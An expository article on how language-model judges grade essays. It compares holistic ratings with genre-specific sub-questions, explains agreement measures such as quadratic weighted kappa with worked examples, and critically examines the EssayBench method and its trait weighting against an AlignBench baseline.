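# Sub-questions or a single rating: how language models grade long-form writing, and how far they agree with human raters

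## Grading writing with a language model: methods and measures of agreement

Automated essay scoring, the use of computers to grade written work, dates from the 1960s, when Project Essay Grade predicted human grades from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems used many more linguistic features and learned from large sets of human-graded essays. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, don't need such a training set. A teacher can describe the task in ordinary words, paste in an essay and get a grade. Research on this use is recent. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies that compared LLM grades with human ones, and only three of them date from before 2024.

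A language model prompted to grade a text, or to choose between texts, is called an LLM judge. It can be set up to give a single overall grade or to answer a set of narrower questions, whose answers a formula then combines. Examiners argued over the same choice for most of the twentieth century. Researchers usually compare the two designs by how closely each matches human grades, which can be measured in several ways.

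### What the judge receives and returns

The judge receives one block of text, which normally contains an instruction, the assignment, the piece of writing and a rubric, meaning the written criteria and score descriptions the grader should apply. The rubric can be very short. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tried two versions on persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The short prompt gave only a scale from 1 to 6 and a note that its steps are equal. The long one added a description of each level, from "clear and consistent mastery" at 6 down to "severe flaws" at 1. Prompts can also include the context that human graders had. Those printed in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) include the facts that an eighth-grader wrote the essay as a first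 draft in forty-five minutes and that spelling and grammar do not count.

The model's reply is also text, and a program extracts the score from it. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the model write its reasoning first and then a whole number from 1 to 10. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) instead calls for a single integer from 0 to 100 and forbids any explanation.

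All of these are forms of pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one text at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts written for the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The judge doesn't have to decide what a 4 means, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, from 435 for thirty essays to 499,500 for a thousand. Pairwise comparison also only ranks the texts. A teacher who knows that one essay is better than another still doesn't know whether either of them passes, which is why *RealMath-Eval* (2026) assigns pairwise judging to collecting preferences and pointwise scoring to grading and feedback.

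It is less clear which format is more trustworthy. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairwise comparison was typically more reliable. However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that when the worse text was given irrelevant features that judges favour, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for pointwise scores. Most research on essay grading uses pointwise scores because schools do.

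### Holistic and analytic scoring before language models

In holistic scoring, a reader gives the whole essay one mark. In analytic scoring, the reader gives separate marks for traits such as ideas, organisation and grammar, and may add them up. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, define holistic scoring more strictly, requiring the final mark to come from at least two independent ratings. By that definition, a single grade from one run of an LLM judge doesn't count as holistic scoring and is closer to what they call connoisseurship, where one reader marks the essay and nobody checks the mark. The looser definition is now more common, and "holistic rating" here means any overall score that a grader gives directly.

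In the first large comparison, in Britain around 1934, Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers mark 75 school essays by general impression on a hundred-point scale. They then marked 75 more essays of similar quality on separate scales for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks were more widely spread and less lenient than the analytic marks. The psychologist Cyril Burt, who worked on the statistics, noted that pooling several readers' impressions gave a more reliable mark than any one reader's.

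The county of Devon applied that idea in 1940. Four teachers quickly read each of about 2,500 entrance essays and marked it on a 13-point scale, and the examiners averaged the four marks. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the scheme, defended it in 1949 by noting that when he scored essays trait by trait, the one that was obviously best often did not get the highest mark. "The total gestalt is more than the sum of the parts", he wrote. He granted that analytic marking had clear advantages for teaching, so his case for the single mark was limited to selection, where the mark is used only to decide who gets in.

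Later writers added practical arguments on both sides, and Park gives the standard list in *Scoring Procedures for Assessing Writing*. A holistic mark is quick because it takes one decision per essay, but it hides the difference between a student with good ideas and poor grammar and another with the reverse. That difference matters most for people writing in a second language. Analytic scores show it, and inexperienced raters find explicit trait scales easier to learn. However, analytic scoring is slow, and the score for one trait can influence the next (a halo effect). Critics also object to the premise that the qualities of a text can be judged separately. When a language model is the rater, the other arguments still apply, but the argument about time is much weaker because even fifty questions about an essay take up no human rater's time.

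Early experiments don't settle whether either method made human readers more consistent. B. M. D. Cast compared twelve teachers' marking of forty compositions in 1939 and found that analytic marking was best at telling the candidates apart, with general impression almost equal to it. Coward (1950), in *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, compared "atomistic" and "holistic" grading. As Haswell and Elliot point out, she told only the holistic readers to spread their marks over the whole scale, which confounds the comparison. Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading*, had four readers mark history essays both ways, with one score or with three, and found no definite difference in reliability. They did find that readers differed from one another and that the same reader's standards shifted from day to day.

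In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton sent 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, among them English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, and gave them no common standard. On a nine-point scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and the median correlation between two readers was 0.31. American testing bodies later responded to such disagreement with a form of holistic scoring that included rater training and sample essays for each level. Huot, in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, describes holistic scoring as a procedure devised to make independent readers agree.

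### One essay graded three ways

Suppose the assignment is: "Should the town close Main Street to cars on Saturdays? Argue for one side." A student hands in this:

> The town should close Main Street to cars on Saturdays. Last summer they closed it for the fair and my aunt's bakery sold out by noon. Children could walk there safely. Some people say parking will be a problem, but they can just walk. For these reason I think the town should do it.

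A judge that gives a holistic rating might return 4 out of 6, perhaps with a sentence about a clear position and thin reasoning. A judge that scores traits returns the four scores in the second column below, and their unweighted average is also 4. In the third design, the judge answers sub-questions, which are narrow questions about each trait. In this example, the answers are yes or no.

| Trait | Trait score (1–6) | Sub-questions and answers |
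|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 | Does the essay take a side? Yes. Does it hold that side to the end? Yes. |
| Evidence | 4 | Does it give a specific example? Yes. Does it explain how the example supports the claim? No. Does it support a second reason? No. |
| Opposing view | 3 | Does it mention an objection? Yes. Does it answer the objection with a reason? No. |
| Language | 4 | Is every sentence clear on first reading? Yes. Is the grammar free of errors? No. |

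Someone has to choose an aggregation rule to turn the yes-or-no answers into one score. A simple rule is to take the share of yes answers within each trait, average the four shares, and rescale the result to run from 1 to 6, which gives 3.9. Counting all nine answers equally gives 3.8, because evidence has three questions and so gets more weight. The overall grade barely changes here, but the grade for evidence does. The judge gave the bakery anecdote a 4 when it scored the trait directly, while one yes out of three gives only 2.7.

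Surveys of LLM evaluation use similar categories. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic, analytic and "atomic" rubrics. An atomic rubric is a list of yes-or-no propositions. A rubric like the one in the table, which groups sub-questions under traits and traits under an overall score, is a hierarchical rubric.

### Measures of agreement

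To test any of these designs, researchers take essays with known human grades and run the judge on them. Write $h_i$ for the human reference score of essay $i$ (often an average over several raters), $m_i$ for the judge's score, and $n$ for the number of essays. Exact agreement is the share of essays for which $m_i = h_i$. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, and the mean signed error keeps the direction:

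$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i - h_i| \qquad \text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - h_i)$$

A negative signed error means the judge is harsher than the humans on average. A consistent tendency to be harsher or more lenient is a severity bias.

The standard measure in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa. To compute it, make a grid with the human scores down the side and the judge's scores along the top. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of essays that humans scored $i$ and the judge scored $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the share that would land in that cell by chance, if the judge handed out the same mix of scores without regard to which essay got which; it is the row total times the column total. Each cell has a penalty of $(i-j)^2$, so a miss of one point costs 1 and a miss of five points costs 25. Let $P_O$ be the average penalty under the actual shares and $P_E$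 the average penalty under the chance shares. Then

$$P_O = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 O_{ij} \qquad P_E = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 E_{ij} \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{P_O}{P_E}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows the convention that 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and 0.8 or higher is almost perfect.

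An equivalent formula in de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, makes it easier to see what lowers kappa. With $s_{hm}$ for the covariance of the two sets of scores, $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$ for their variances, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ for their means,

$$\kappa = \frac{2 s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + \frac{n}{n-1}(\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

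Kappa falls when the two sets of scores don't move together, when one is more spread out than the other, and when their averages differ. Pearson's correlation, $s_{hm}/(s_h s_m)$, is affected only by the first.

Rank correlations discard still more and look only at order. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of essays and counts those that judge and humans put in the same order ($n_c$) and in opposite orders ($n_d$). The common version, tau-b, corrects for ties:

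$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

where $n_0 = n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the human and in the judge's scores. De Raadt and colleagues note that rho is typically about one and a half times tau. A rho of 0.6 in one study and a tau of 0.4 in another may therefore describe equally good judges.

When three or more raters score the same texts, researchers can measure agreement with a multi-rater version of kappa or with Krippendorff's alpha, which is $1 - D_o/D_e$. For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the collection. Researchers use these coefficients mostly to measure how far human raters agree with each other before comparing a language model's ratings with theirs.

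### Five essays

Humans give five essays the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Judge A gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The order is the same, so both rank correlations are 1. No score matches, so exact agreement is 0. For kappa, the penalty is the squared difference between the two scores, which is 1 for every essay. The chance penalty, averaged over all 25 ways of pairing a human score with a judge score, is 5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.8. By the usual convention, this is almost perfect agreement, even though Judge A scored every essay one point higher than the humans did.

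Two more invented judges score the same essays. Judge B gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, swapping the scores of the best two essays, and Judge C gives every essay a 3.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Mean signed error | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.0 | 0.9 | undefined |
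| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.8 | undefined |

A does better than B on rank correlation, but on exact agreement it does worse than even C, which gives every essay the same score. Which judge is better depends on how the school will use the scores. If it only wants to give a prize to the best essay, A is better than B, because B would choose the second-best essay. A's error is also the easiest to correct, by subtracting one point from every score.

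Kappa depends on the essays as well as on the judge. Suppose the humans had given 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and A had again been one point too high each time. The errors are the same, but the human scores are closer together, so chance would produce smaller differences and kappa drops from 0.8 to 0.32. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) tests how kappa behaves as the dataset size, balance of scores and score range vary. It finds cases where kappa is unstable or misleading, and recommends variants of another coefficient, Gwet's AC2.

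De Raadt and colleagues are less concerned about which measure is used. In their data, the four correlation coefficients they studied led to the same conclusion in virtually all cases, and quadratic weighted kappa usually did too. They show that kappa and the Pearson correlation differ little when the two raters have similar means and spreads. That is a fair assumption for two trained teachers but a poor one for many LLM judges, which can score a full point lower than humans on a five-point scale.

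The choice of measure can change which trait a model appears to grade better. Kucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, on a set of essays by learners of English. With the short prompt, kappa was highest for the trait "language" (0.46, against 0.39 for "content"). But language also had a larger severity bias than content (−0.50 against +0.18) and lower exact agreement (7.6% against 10.9%).

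On their persuasive essays, moving from the short prompt to the full rubric raised kappa modestly, from 0.53 to 0.60, but raised exact agreement from 17% to 47%. Much of that jump may have little to do with judgement. The human grades are whole numbers, so a fractional score such as 3.5 can never match one exactly. Unless the table contains a mistake, the model must have returned some fractional scores under the short prompt, because whole-number scores that missed 83% of the time would give a mean absolute error of at least 0.83, and the reported error is 0.73.

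Studies differ in how they measure agreement. Li and colleagues collected 65 studies and recorded kappa for 38 and a correlation for 22. The kappas ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and the correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. The correlations were somewhat higher overall, as expected, because a correlation doesn't fall when a model is consistently harsher than the human raters. It is therefore unwise to compare a correlation from one paper with a kappa from another and conclude that the method with the larger number is better. Some studies reported only their best result from many prompts and models. Most of the judges were versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so these ranges provide little evidence about current models. Human grades are also an imperfect standard, and no coefficient corrects for their flaws.

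### Single texts and whole systems

Everything so far concerns item-level agreement, which is agreement on the scores of individual texts. Researchers who use judges to compare how well language models write often report system-level agreement instead. They average the scores of each model's texts and check whether the judge and the human raters agree on the averages.

A judge can agree perfectly with humans at the system level and still disagree with them on individual stories. Suppose three models write two stories each. Humans give the first model's stories 1 and 3, the second's 2 and 4, and the third's 3 and 5. The judge reverses each pair, giving 3 and 1, 4 and 2, and 5 and 3. The models' averages are 2, 3 and 4 under both sets of scores, so system-level agreement is perfect, but quadratic weighted kappa over the six stories is −0.2, slightly worse than chance. This judge is good enough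 for ranking the three models, because its errors cancel within each average, but not for grading a student on one essay, where there is no other score to offset the error.

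## The case for genre-specific sub-questions

The sub-questions about the Main Street essay asked whether it took a side, gave an example and answered an objection. Those questions suit an argument but would be nearly useless for a ghost story, which doesn't argue for a position. A single rubric for both texts would have to rely on qualities that all good writing shares, such as fluency, relevance and coherence.

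Supporters of genre-specific sub-questions argue that these general criteria no longer work, at least for text by language models. Current models almost always produce fluent, relevant and coherent prose, so nearly every text gets a high mark, and the marks don't show which text is better or what is wrong with the worse one. The qualities that still vary depend on the genre. An argument needs sound logic and good evidence, while a story needs a plot that holds together and characters with voices of their own. Description depends on imagery and sensory detail, and an explanation has to be clear, well ordered and accurate. Supporters therefore think a judge should get a separate set of narrow questions for each genre. *EssayBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, builds a complete grading method on it and tests the method against human raters.

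Other studies, reviewed in *Style over Story* (2025), give the argument some support. They found that stories by language models do well on readability and structure but lag behind in originality, character development and suspense, which a fluency score can't measure.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested LLM judges on pairs of texts with the easy signals removed. They collected 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, across eight broad genres. They excluded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, as well as pairs with a large difference in length. They kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. They asked 14 LLM judges, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to pick the better text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. On average, the judges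 agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Accuracy also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the annotators' choice in 80% of the English poetry pairs but only 35% of the English script pairs, and the figures for o3 were 72% and 22%. The percentages imply only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so one judge's figure means little by itself. But all 14 judges scored at least 50% on English poetry, and 13 of them scored below 50% on English scripts.

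The annotators in that study had detailed standards for each genre, while the judges had one instruction for everything. The results fit the argument from genre, but Ying and colleagues did not rerun the judges with the genre standards in the prompt, so it is unknown whether that would have helped. Other remedies may also work. A small reward model (a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer) that reasons before it chooses reached 81.8% on the English pairs without a list of questions for each genre.

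### How EssayBench grades an essay

EssayBench is a set of 728 Chinese writing prompts that Gao and colleagues took from chatbot users and school examinations. The prompts cover four genres that Chinese schools teach: argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository essays. Some prompts give only a genre and a topic, while others add constraints such as a length or an intended reader.

Each genre has its own six traits. In the conference version of *EssayBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) say they derived the traits from the scoring guides of two collections of English essays and from China's high-school curriculum standards. They assign each trait a depth from 0 (a basic requirement) to 3 (an advanced one) and write two to six sub-questions for it.

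To grade an essay, a program sends the judge the prompt, the essay and all the sub-questions for that genre in a single message. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. It must briefly explain each score, cite evidence from the text and be as strict as possible. Gao and colleagues use scores even though the questions are worded for a yes or no ("Is the amount of evidence sufficient?"), because they consider yes-or-no answers too coarse. A formula then combines the answers into trait scores and the trait scores into a total.

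The questions for arguments and for stories have little in common. In an argument, the judge has to consider questions such as "Are opposing viewpoints analyzed and critiqued objectively?" and whether the cited data and examples are reliable. The questions for narratives include "Do characters' words and behaviors align logically with their personalities?" and whether one small incident can reveal a deeper theme. Both sets cover structure, but an argument should proceed in a clear chain of points, while a story can gain from a flashback that builds suspense.

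The separation between genres isn't perfect. For descriptive essays, the printed Chinese questions about the writer's perspective repeat the narrative list's questions about choice of material, although the English translation beside them has different questions.

Gao and colleagues print three essays graded with this method. The prompt asked for an argumentative essay, suitable for high-school students, on the meaning, challenges and beauty of life. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It gave 8.7 to an essay by another DeepSeek model, 7.0 to one by GPT-3.5 and 6.3 to one by Llama 3.1 70B. Its comments criticized GPT-3.5's examples, a doctor and an artist, as remote from a teenager's life, and Llama's mention of a rainy spring evening as having little to do with its point. They also criticized all three essays for ignoring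 opposing views. A fluency rating would not cover any of these problems. Such comments could help a student revise even if the total score were no more accurate than a general one.

### What the depth weights do

The weight of a trait is 3 raised to the power of its depth $d$, so the four possible weights are 1, 3, 9 and 27. If $S_t$ is the score for trait $t$, the total on the original scale is

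$$\text{total} = \frac{\sum_t 3^{d_t} S_t}{\sum_t 3^{d_t}}$$

The weights for an argumentative essay add up to 76. Gao and colleagues' "argument" trait covers the clarity and depth of the thesis.

| Trait | Depth | Weight | Share of total, answers averaged | Number of questions | Share of total, answers summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument (thesis) | 0 | 1 | 1.3% | 5 | 1.8% |
| Evidence | 1 | 3 | 3.9% | 5 | 5.3% |
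| Argumentation methods | 2 | 9 | 11.8% | 4 | 12.8% |
| Logical development | 2 | 9 | 11.8% | 4 | 12.8% |
| Expression | 3 | 27 | 35.5% | 3 | 28.8% |
| Ending | 3 | 27 | 35.5% | 4 | 38.4% |

The table has two columns of shares because Gao and colleagues describe the trait score in two ways. Their formula adds up the answers within a trait, but they prompt the judge to average them. Adding gives more weight to traits with more questions, as in the Main Street example, so expression loses about seven percentage points and the ending gains three. The printed examples have totals between 1 and 10, which fits averaging better, although a program could also rescale a sum. Two of the examples contain 29 numbered answers, four more than the printed list of questions, so the shares in the last column are approximate.

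The thesis counts for less than 2% of the total under both methods, while expression and ending together count for 71% with averages and 67% with sums. With averages, an essay whose thesis scores 1 instead of 10 loses only 0.12 points out of 10 if its other scores stay the same.

The choice of weights can change which of two essays ranks higher. In an invented example, the first essay scores 9 for thesis, evidence, methods and logic, but 6 for expression and 5 for its ending. The second scores 5 on each of the four reasoning traits and 9 for both expression and ending. The first essay scores higher overall with equal weights, 7.8 to 6.3, but the second scores higher with the depth weights, 7.8 to 6.5.

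The other genres are weighted just as unevenly. In a narrative essay, the choice of material makes up 54% of the total and "language and style" 2%. In a descriptive essay, sensory detail makes up 52%. In an expository essay, the variety and fitness of the explanatory methods (such as definition, comparison and example) make up 64%, and the accuracy of the content makes up 2.4%.

### Basic and advanced traits

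The weights are easier to defend than they look. Gao and colleagues treat the traits as a hierarchy in which the advanced ones depend on the basic ones, and several of their questions reflect this. The judge has to decide whether the evidence supports the thesis, whether each paragraph's point fits the thesis, and whether the conclusion returns to the introduction's claims. An essay with no thesis would therefore also lose marks under evidence, logic and ending, and would lose far more than 0.12 points in total.

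A second defence follows from the claim that general criteria no longer separate good texts. If every essay in a set states its thesis clearly, they all get the same thesis score, which can't affect their order whatever its weight. It makes sense to put the weight on traits where the essays differ.

This defence works poorly for expression, however. The three questions under that trait cover precise wording, logically coherent language and varied sentences. These qualities are close to the fluency and coherence that Gao and colleagues regard as no longer informative, yet expression has the highest weight in arguments. When answers are averaged, each of its three questions counts as much as all four questions on logical development combined. In narratives, where one might expect style to matter more, language is a basic trait with the lowest weight.

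Accuracy in expository essays is an even harder case, because the other traits don't depend on it in the same way. A writer can define terms, draw comparisons and give numbers skilfully and still be wrong. If the accuracy score falls from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, the total falls by 0.2 points, a penalty few teachers would find acceptable for an inaccurate essay on how vaccines work.

The base of 3 is also a choice. Expression and ending would make up 59% of an argumentative grade with a base of 2, and 33% with equal weights. Gao and colleagues say their observations and preliminary experiments showed that traits contribute unequally, but they report results only with a base of 3 and with no depth weights. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead had a language model set the weights for each Chinese writing task, and openings and endings together stayed near 10% of the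 content score in every genre.

A school would have more reason to worry about these weights than a researcher who compares language models, because students often forget to state a thesis, which the models in the human study rarely do. Gao and colleagues did not test the method on student essays.

### How well the scores matched human rankings

Gao and colleagues chose 80 prompts for their human study, ten for each combination of genre and prompt type. Seven models each wrote one essay per prompt: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. The seven essays for each prompt make 21 pairs, and three annotators compared each pair, which gives 80 × 21 × 3 = 5,040 labels. The 14 annotators had backgrounds in Chinese linguistics. Each handled about 70 pairs in an eight-hour day, so they had just under seven minutes per pair to read both essays,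 choose the better one or declare a tie, and note a reason.

An essay earned one point each time an annotator preferred it, and these points determined the human ranking of the seven essays for each prompt. All three annotators agreed on 58.1% of pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 36.9%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.469. This counts as moderate agreement, which limits what we can conclude from a match with these rankings.

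DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 served as judges, and two of them graded their own essays along with the others. Gao and colleagues compared a baseline, the general rubric from an earlier Chinese benchmark called AlignBench, with the EssayBench sub-questions, scored both without and with the depth weights. The table gives Spearman's rho between the judge's ranking and the human ranking.

| Judge | AlignBench baseline | Sub-questions, no depth weights | Sub-questions, depth weights |
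|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.674 | 0.646 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.816 |

The full method clearly beat the baseline with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-V3 it scored slightly lower than the baseline, and the gap was larger on Kendall's tau (0.549 against 0.599). The abstract of the 2026 version reports an average improvement of 8.6%, which equals the mean gain in correlation for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 alone (0.086). With DeepSeek-V3 included, the mean gain is 0.055.

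Gao and colleagues conclude that the method works better with stronger judges, because answering so many questions in one reply is a complex task. DeepSeek-R1 got the best results with the method, but it also did so with the baseline. GPT-4o, which had the lowest baseline score of the three, gained the most. Three judges are too few to establish a trend, and all three are now old.

Most of the improvement came from the sub-questions rather than the weights. For GPT-4o, the sub-questions alone added 0.078 to the correlation and the weights added another 0.027. For DeepSeek-R1, the gains were 0.054 and 0.013. Gao and colleagues describe the benefit of the weights as consistent across judges and genres, and it appears in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception is DeepSeek-V3 on argumentative essays, where the weights lowered the correlation from 0.701 to 0.670, both below the baseline's 0.744.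 This result deserves attention because the thesis counts for 1% in that genre, though it rests on 20 prompts and one judge.

If genre-specific questions help by covering what general criteria miss, they should help most in the genres that general criteria fit worst. Gao and colleagues expected these to be narrative and descriptive writing, since a general rubric already covers logic and clarity. The next table shows the correlations for the baseline before the arrow and for the full method after it.

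| Judge | Argumentative | Narrative | Descriptive | Expository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.744 → 0.670 | 0.635 → 0.648 | 0.656 → 0.796 | 0.656 → 0.554 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 → 0.754 | 0.582 → 0.773 | 0.642 → 0.700 | 0.700 → 0.707 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.745 → 0.795 | 0.764 → 0.838 | 0.709 → 0.839 | 0.778 → 0.791 |

Averaged over the three judges, the gain was 0.11 for descriptive essays, 0.09 for narratives and 0.05 for argumentative essays, while expository essays showed a loss of 0.03. The argument from genre predicts this pattern, which supports it better than the overall correlations do. The results for individual judges and genres are erratic, though. GPT-4o gained almost as much on argumentative essays as on narratives, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.10 on expository essays.

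### Separating good essays from middling ones

Gao and colleagues more directly tested the claim that general criteria no longer separate good writing from better. They took the top, middle and bottom essays from the human rankings and measured how often a judge gave the higher-ranked essay in a pair the higher score. Chance is 0.5. The table again shows the baseline before the arrow and the full method after it.

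| Essays compared | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and middle | 0.56 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.79 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Top and bottom | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.93 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.99 |

The baseline was good at identifying bad essays but not much better than chance at telling the best essay from the middle one, which is the weakness that critics of general criteria describe. The sub-questions helped GPT-4o and helped DeepSeek-R1 considerably. They made no difference to DeepSeek-V3 on the top and middle essays and made it worse at recognising the bottom ones.

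A larger gap between the scores of better and worse essays doesn't mean that a model judges them more accurately. With DeepSeek-V3, the average gap between top and bottom essays grew from 1.66 to 2.13 points, but the share of comparisons in the right order fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Gao and colleagues point to the larger average gap when they write that the trends hold for all three judges.

The results also help explain how a judge can reach a correlation above 0.6 when it can barely tell good essays apart. Two of the seven writers were much weaker than the rest. When Gao and colleagues later graded whole models on a 100-point scale, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3.1 70B got 40.5 and GPT-3.5 got 51.5, while the other five got between 72.7 and 75.4. Suppose that the annotators always put Llama last and GPT-3.5 second to last, and that a judge did the same but ordered the other five essays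 at random. Without ties, Spearman's rho for $n$ essays is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is here the difference between the two ranks of essay $i$. The two weak essays add nothing to the sum, and a random order of the other five adds 20 on average. The expected correlation is 1 − 120/336, or 0.64. The baseline scored 0.63 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with DeepSeek-V3.

The assumption is too simple, since GPT-3.5 wrote the middling essay in the printed example, but it helps in interpreting the larger correlations. Under it, DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0.749 to 0.816 would mean that its correlation with the annotators on the five strong writers rose from about 0.3 to about 0.5, and GPT-4o's from about zero to 0.25. If so, the overall correlations understate how much the sub-questions helped these two judges with the hard comparisons.

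Even so, sub-questions don't spread the models out much. Of the 15 models Gao and colleagues graded, 12 scored between 71.2 and 76.6. They also found that models write arguments and explanations better than stories and descriptions. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 80.4 on open-ended expository prompts and 67.8 on constrained descriptive ones. Comparing scores across genres is risky when each genre has its own questions and weights, because the descriptive questions may just be harder to satisfy. Comparing two models within one genre is safer. GPT-4o beat DeepSeek-V3 on the constrained descriptive prompts, with 71.7, but lost to it on the open-ended expository ones, with 75.8, a difference that a single average over the genres would hide.

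### What the AlignBench baseline asks for

The baseline in the human study is the grading prompt from *AlignBench* (2023), which already scores separate traits, so the study does not compare sub-questions with a single rating. *AlignBench* is a benchmark of 683 Chinese requests of many kinds, from mathematics to role play, and its grading prompt changes with the kind of request. For writing, the judge scores five traits from 1 to 10: factual accuracy, user satisfaction, logical coherence, creativity and richness. It then chooses an overall score itself. Under the prompt, factual accuracy and user satisfaction are the most important traits and should dominate the overall score.

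The two methods therefore differ in at least four ways. EssayBench has questions for each genre, including about 25 for an argumentative essay, while AlignBench uses the same five traits for all writing. EssayBench also combines the answers with a fixed formula, whereas AlignBench leaves that to the judge. Finally, the rubrics weight traits differently. Factual accuracy is one of AlignBench's two dominant traits, but EssayBench gives it 2.4% of the grade in the only genre where it is a separate trait.

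AlignBench was also designed for a judge that compares the text with a reference answer, which the prompt fixes at a score of 8. Gao and colleagues had no reference essays, so they modified the prompt to work without them, but this left the scale with no fixed point.

The baseline may have had an advantage because the annotators' guidelines put compliance with the prompt first, including its content, intended reader and approximate length. AlignBench covers this under user satisfaction, but EssayBench has no trait for it. EssayBench's prompt includes a general reminder that an essay must follow the user's instructions, but no score depends on that alone, and Gao and colleagues list the omission among their limitations. But the guidelines also told the annotators to judge each essay by the features of its genre, which favours EssayBench.

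The full method's higher rank correlations may also come from its finer scores, which can raise a rank correlation even if the questions are no better suited to the genre. The AlignBench prompt requires a whole number from 1 to 10 as the overall score, so several of the seven essays for a prompt will often tie, while an average over many answers seldom ties. Frequent ties tend to bring Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau closer together. With GPT-4o, the two were closer for the baseline (0.628 and 0.546) than for the full method (0.733 and 0.627), which suggests that the baseline scores tied more often.

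AlignBench's tests suggest that naming several traits isn't enough to improve the grading of writing. With a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, its multi-trait prompt reached an average correlation of 0.544 with human scores on writing tasks, and a plainer prompt with no separate trait scores reached 0.548. If GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 behave similarly, the gain in EssayBench must come from something other than the presence of traits, perhaps the fit to the genre, the larger number of questions, the formula or the finer scores.

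Researchers could test whether the fit between questions and genre matters by grading stories with the argumentative questions and arguments with the narrative ones, while keeping the formula and the number of questions the same. A sharp fall in agreement with the annotators would mean that agreement depends on that fit. If agreement hardly changed, a long list of reasonable questions would be enough, and there would be little reason to write a new list for every genre.

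## The case for explicit weights when answers are combined

The AlignBench prompt lets the judge decide how to combine its five trait scores into an overall score, so two essays can get the same trait scores and different totals. A reader of the output can't tell whether the judge averaged the traits, used the lowest one or let a strong ending outweigh everything else. Feng and colleagues call this problem "negotiation inconsistency". In their view, a judge left to combine the scores switches arbitrarily between averaging them and stressing particular traits, even for the same instruction.

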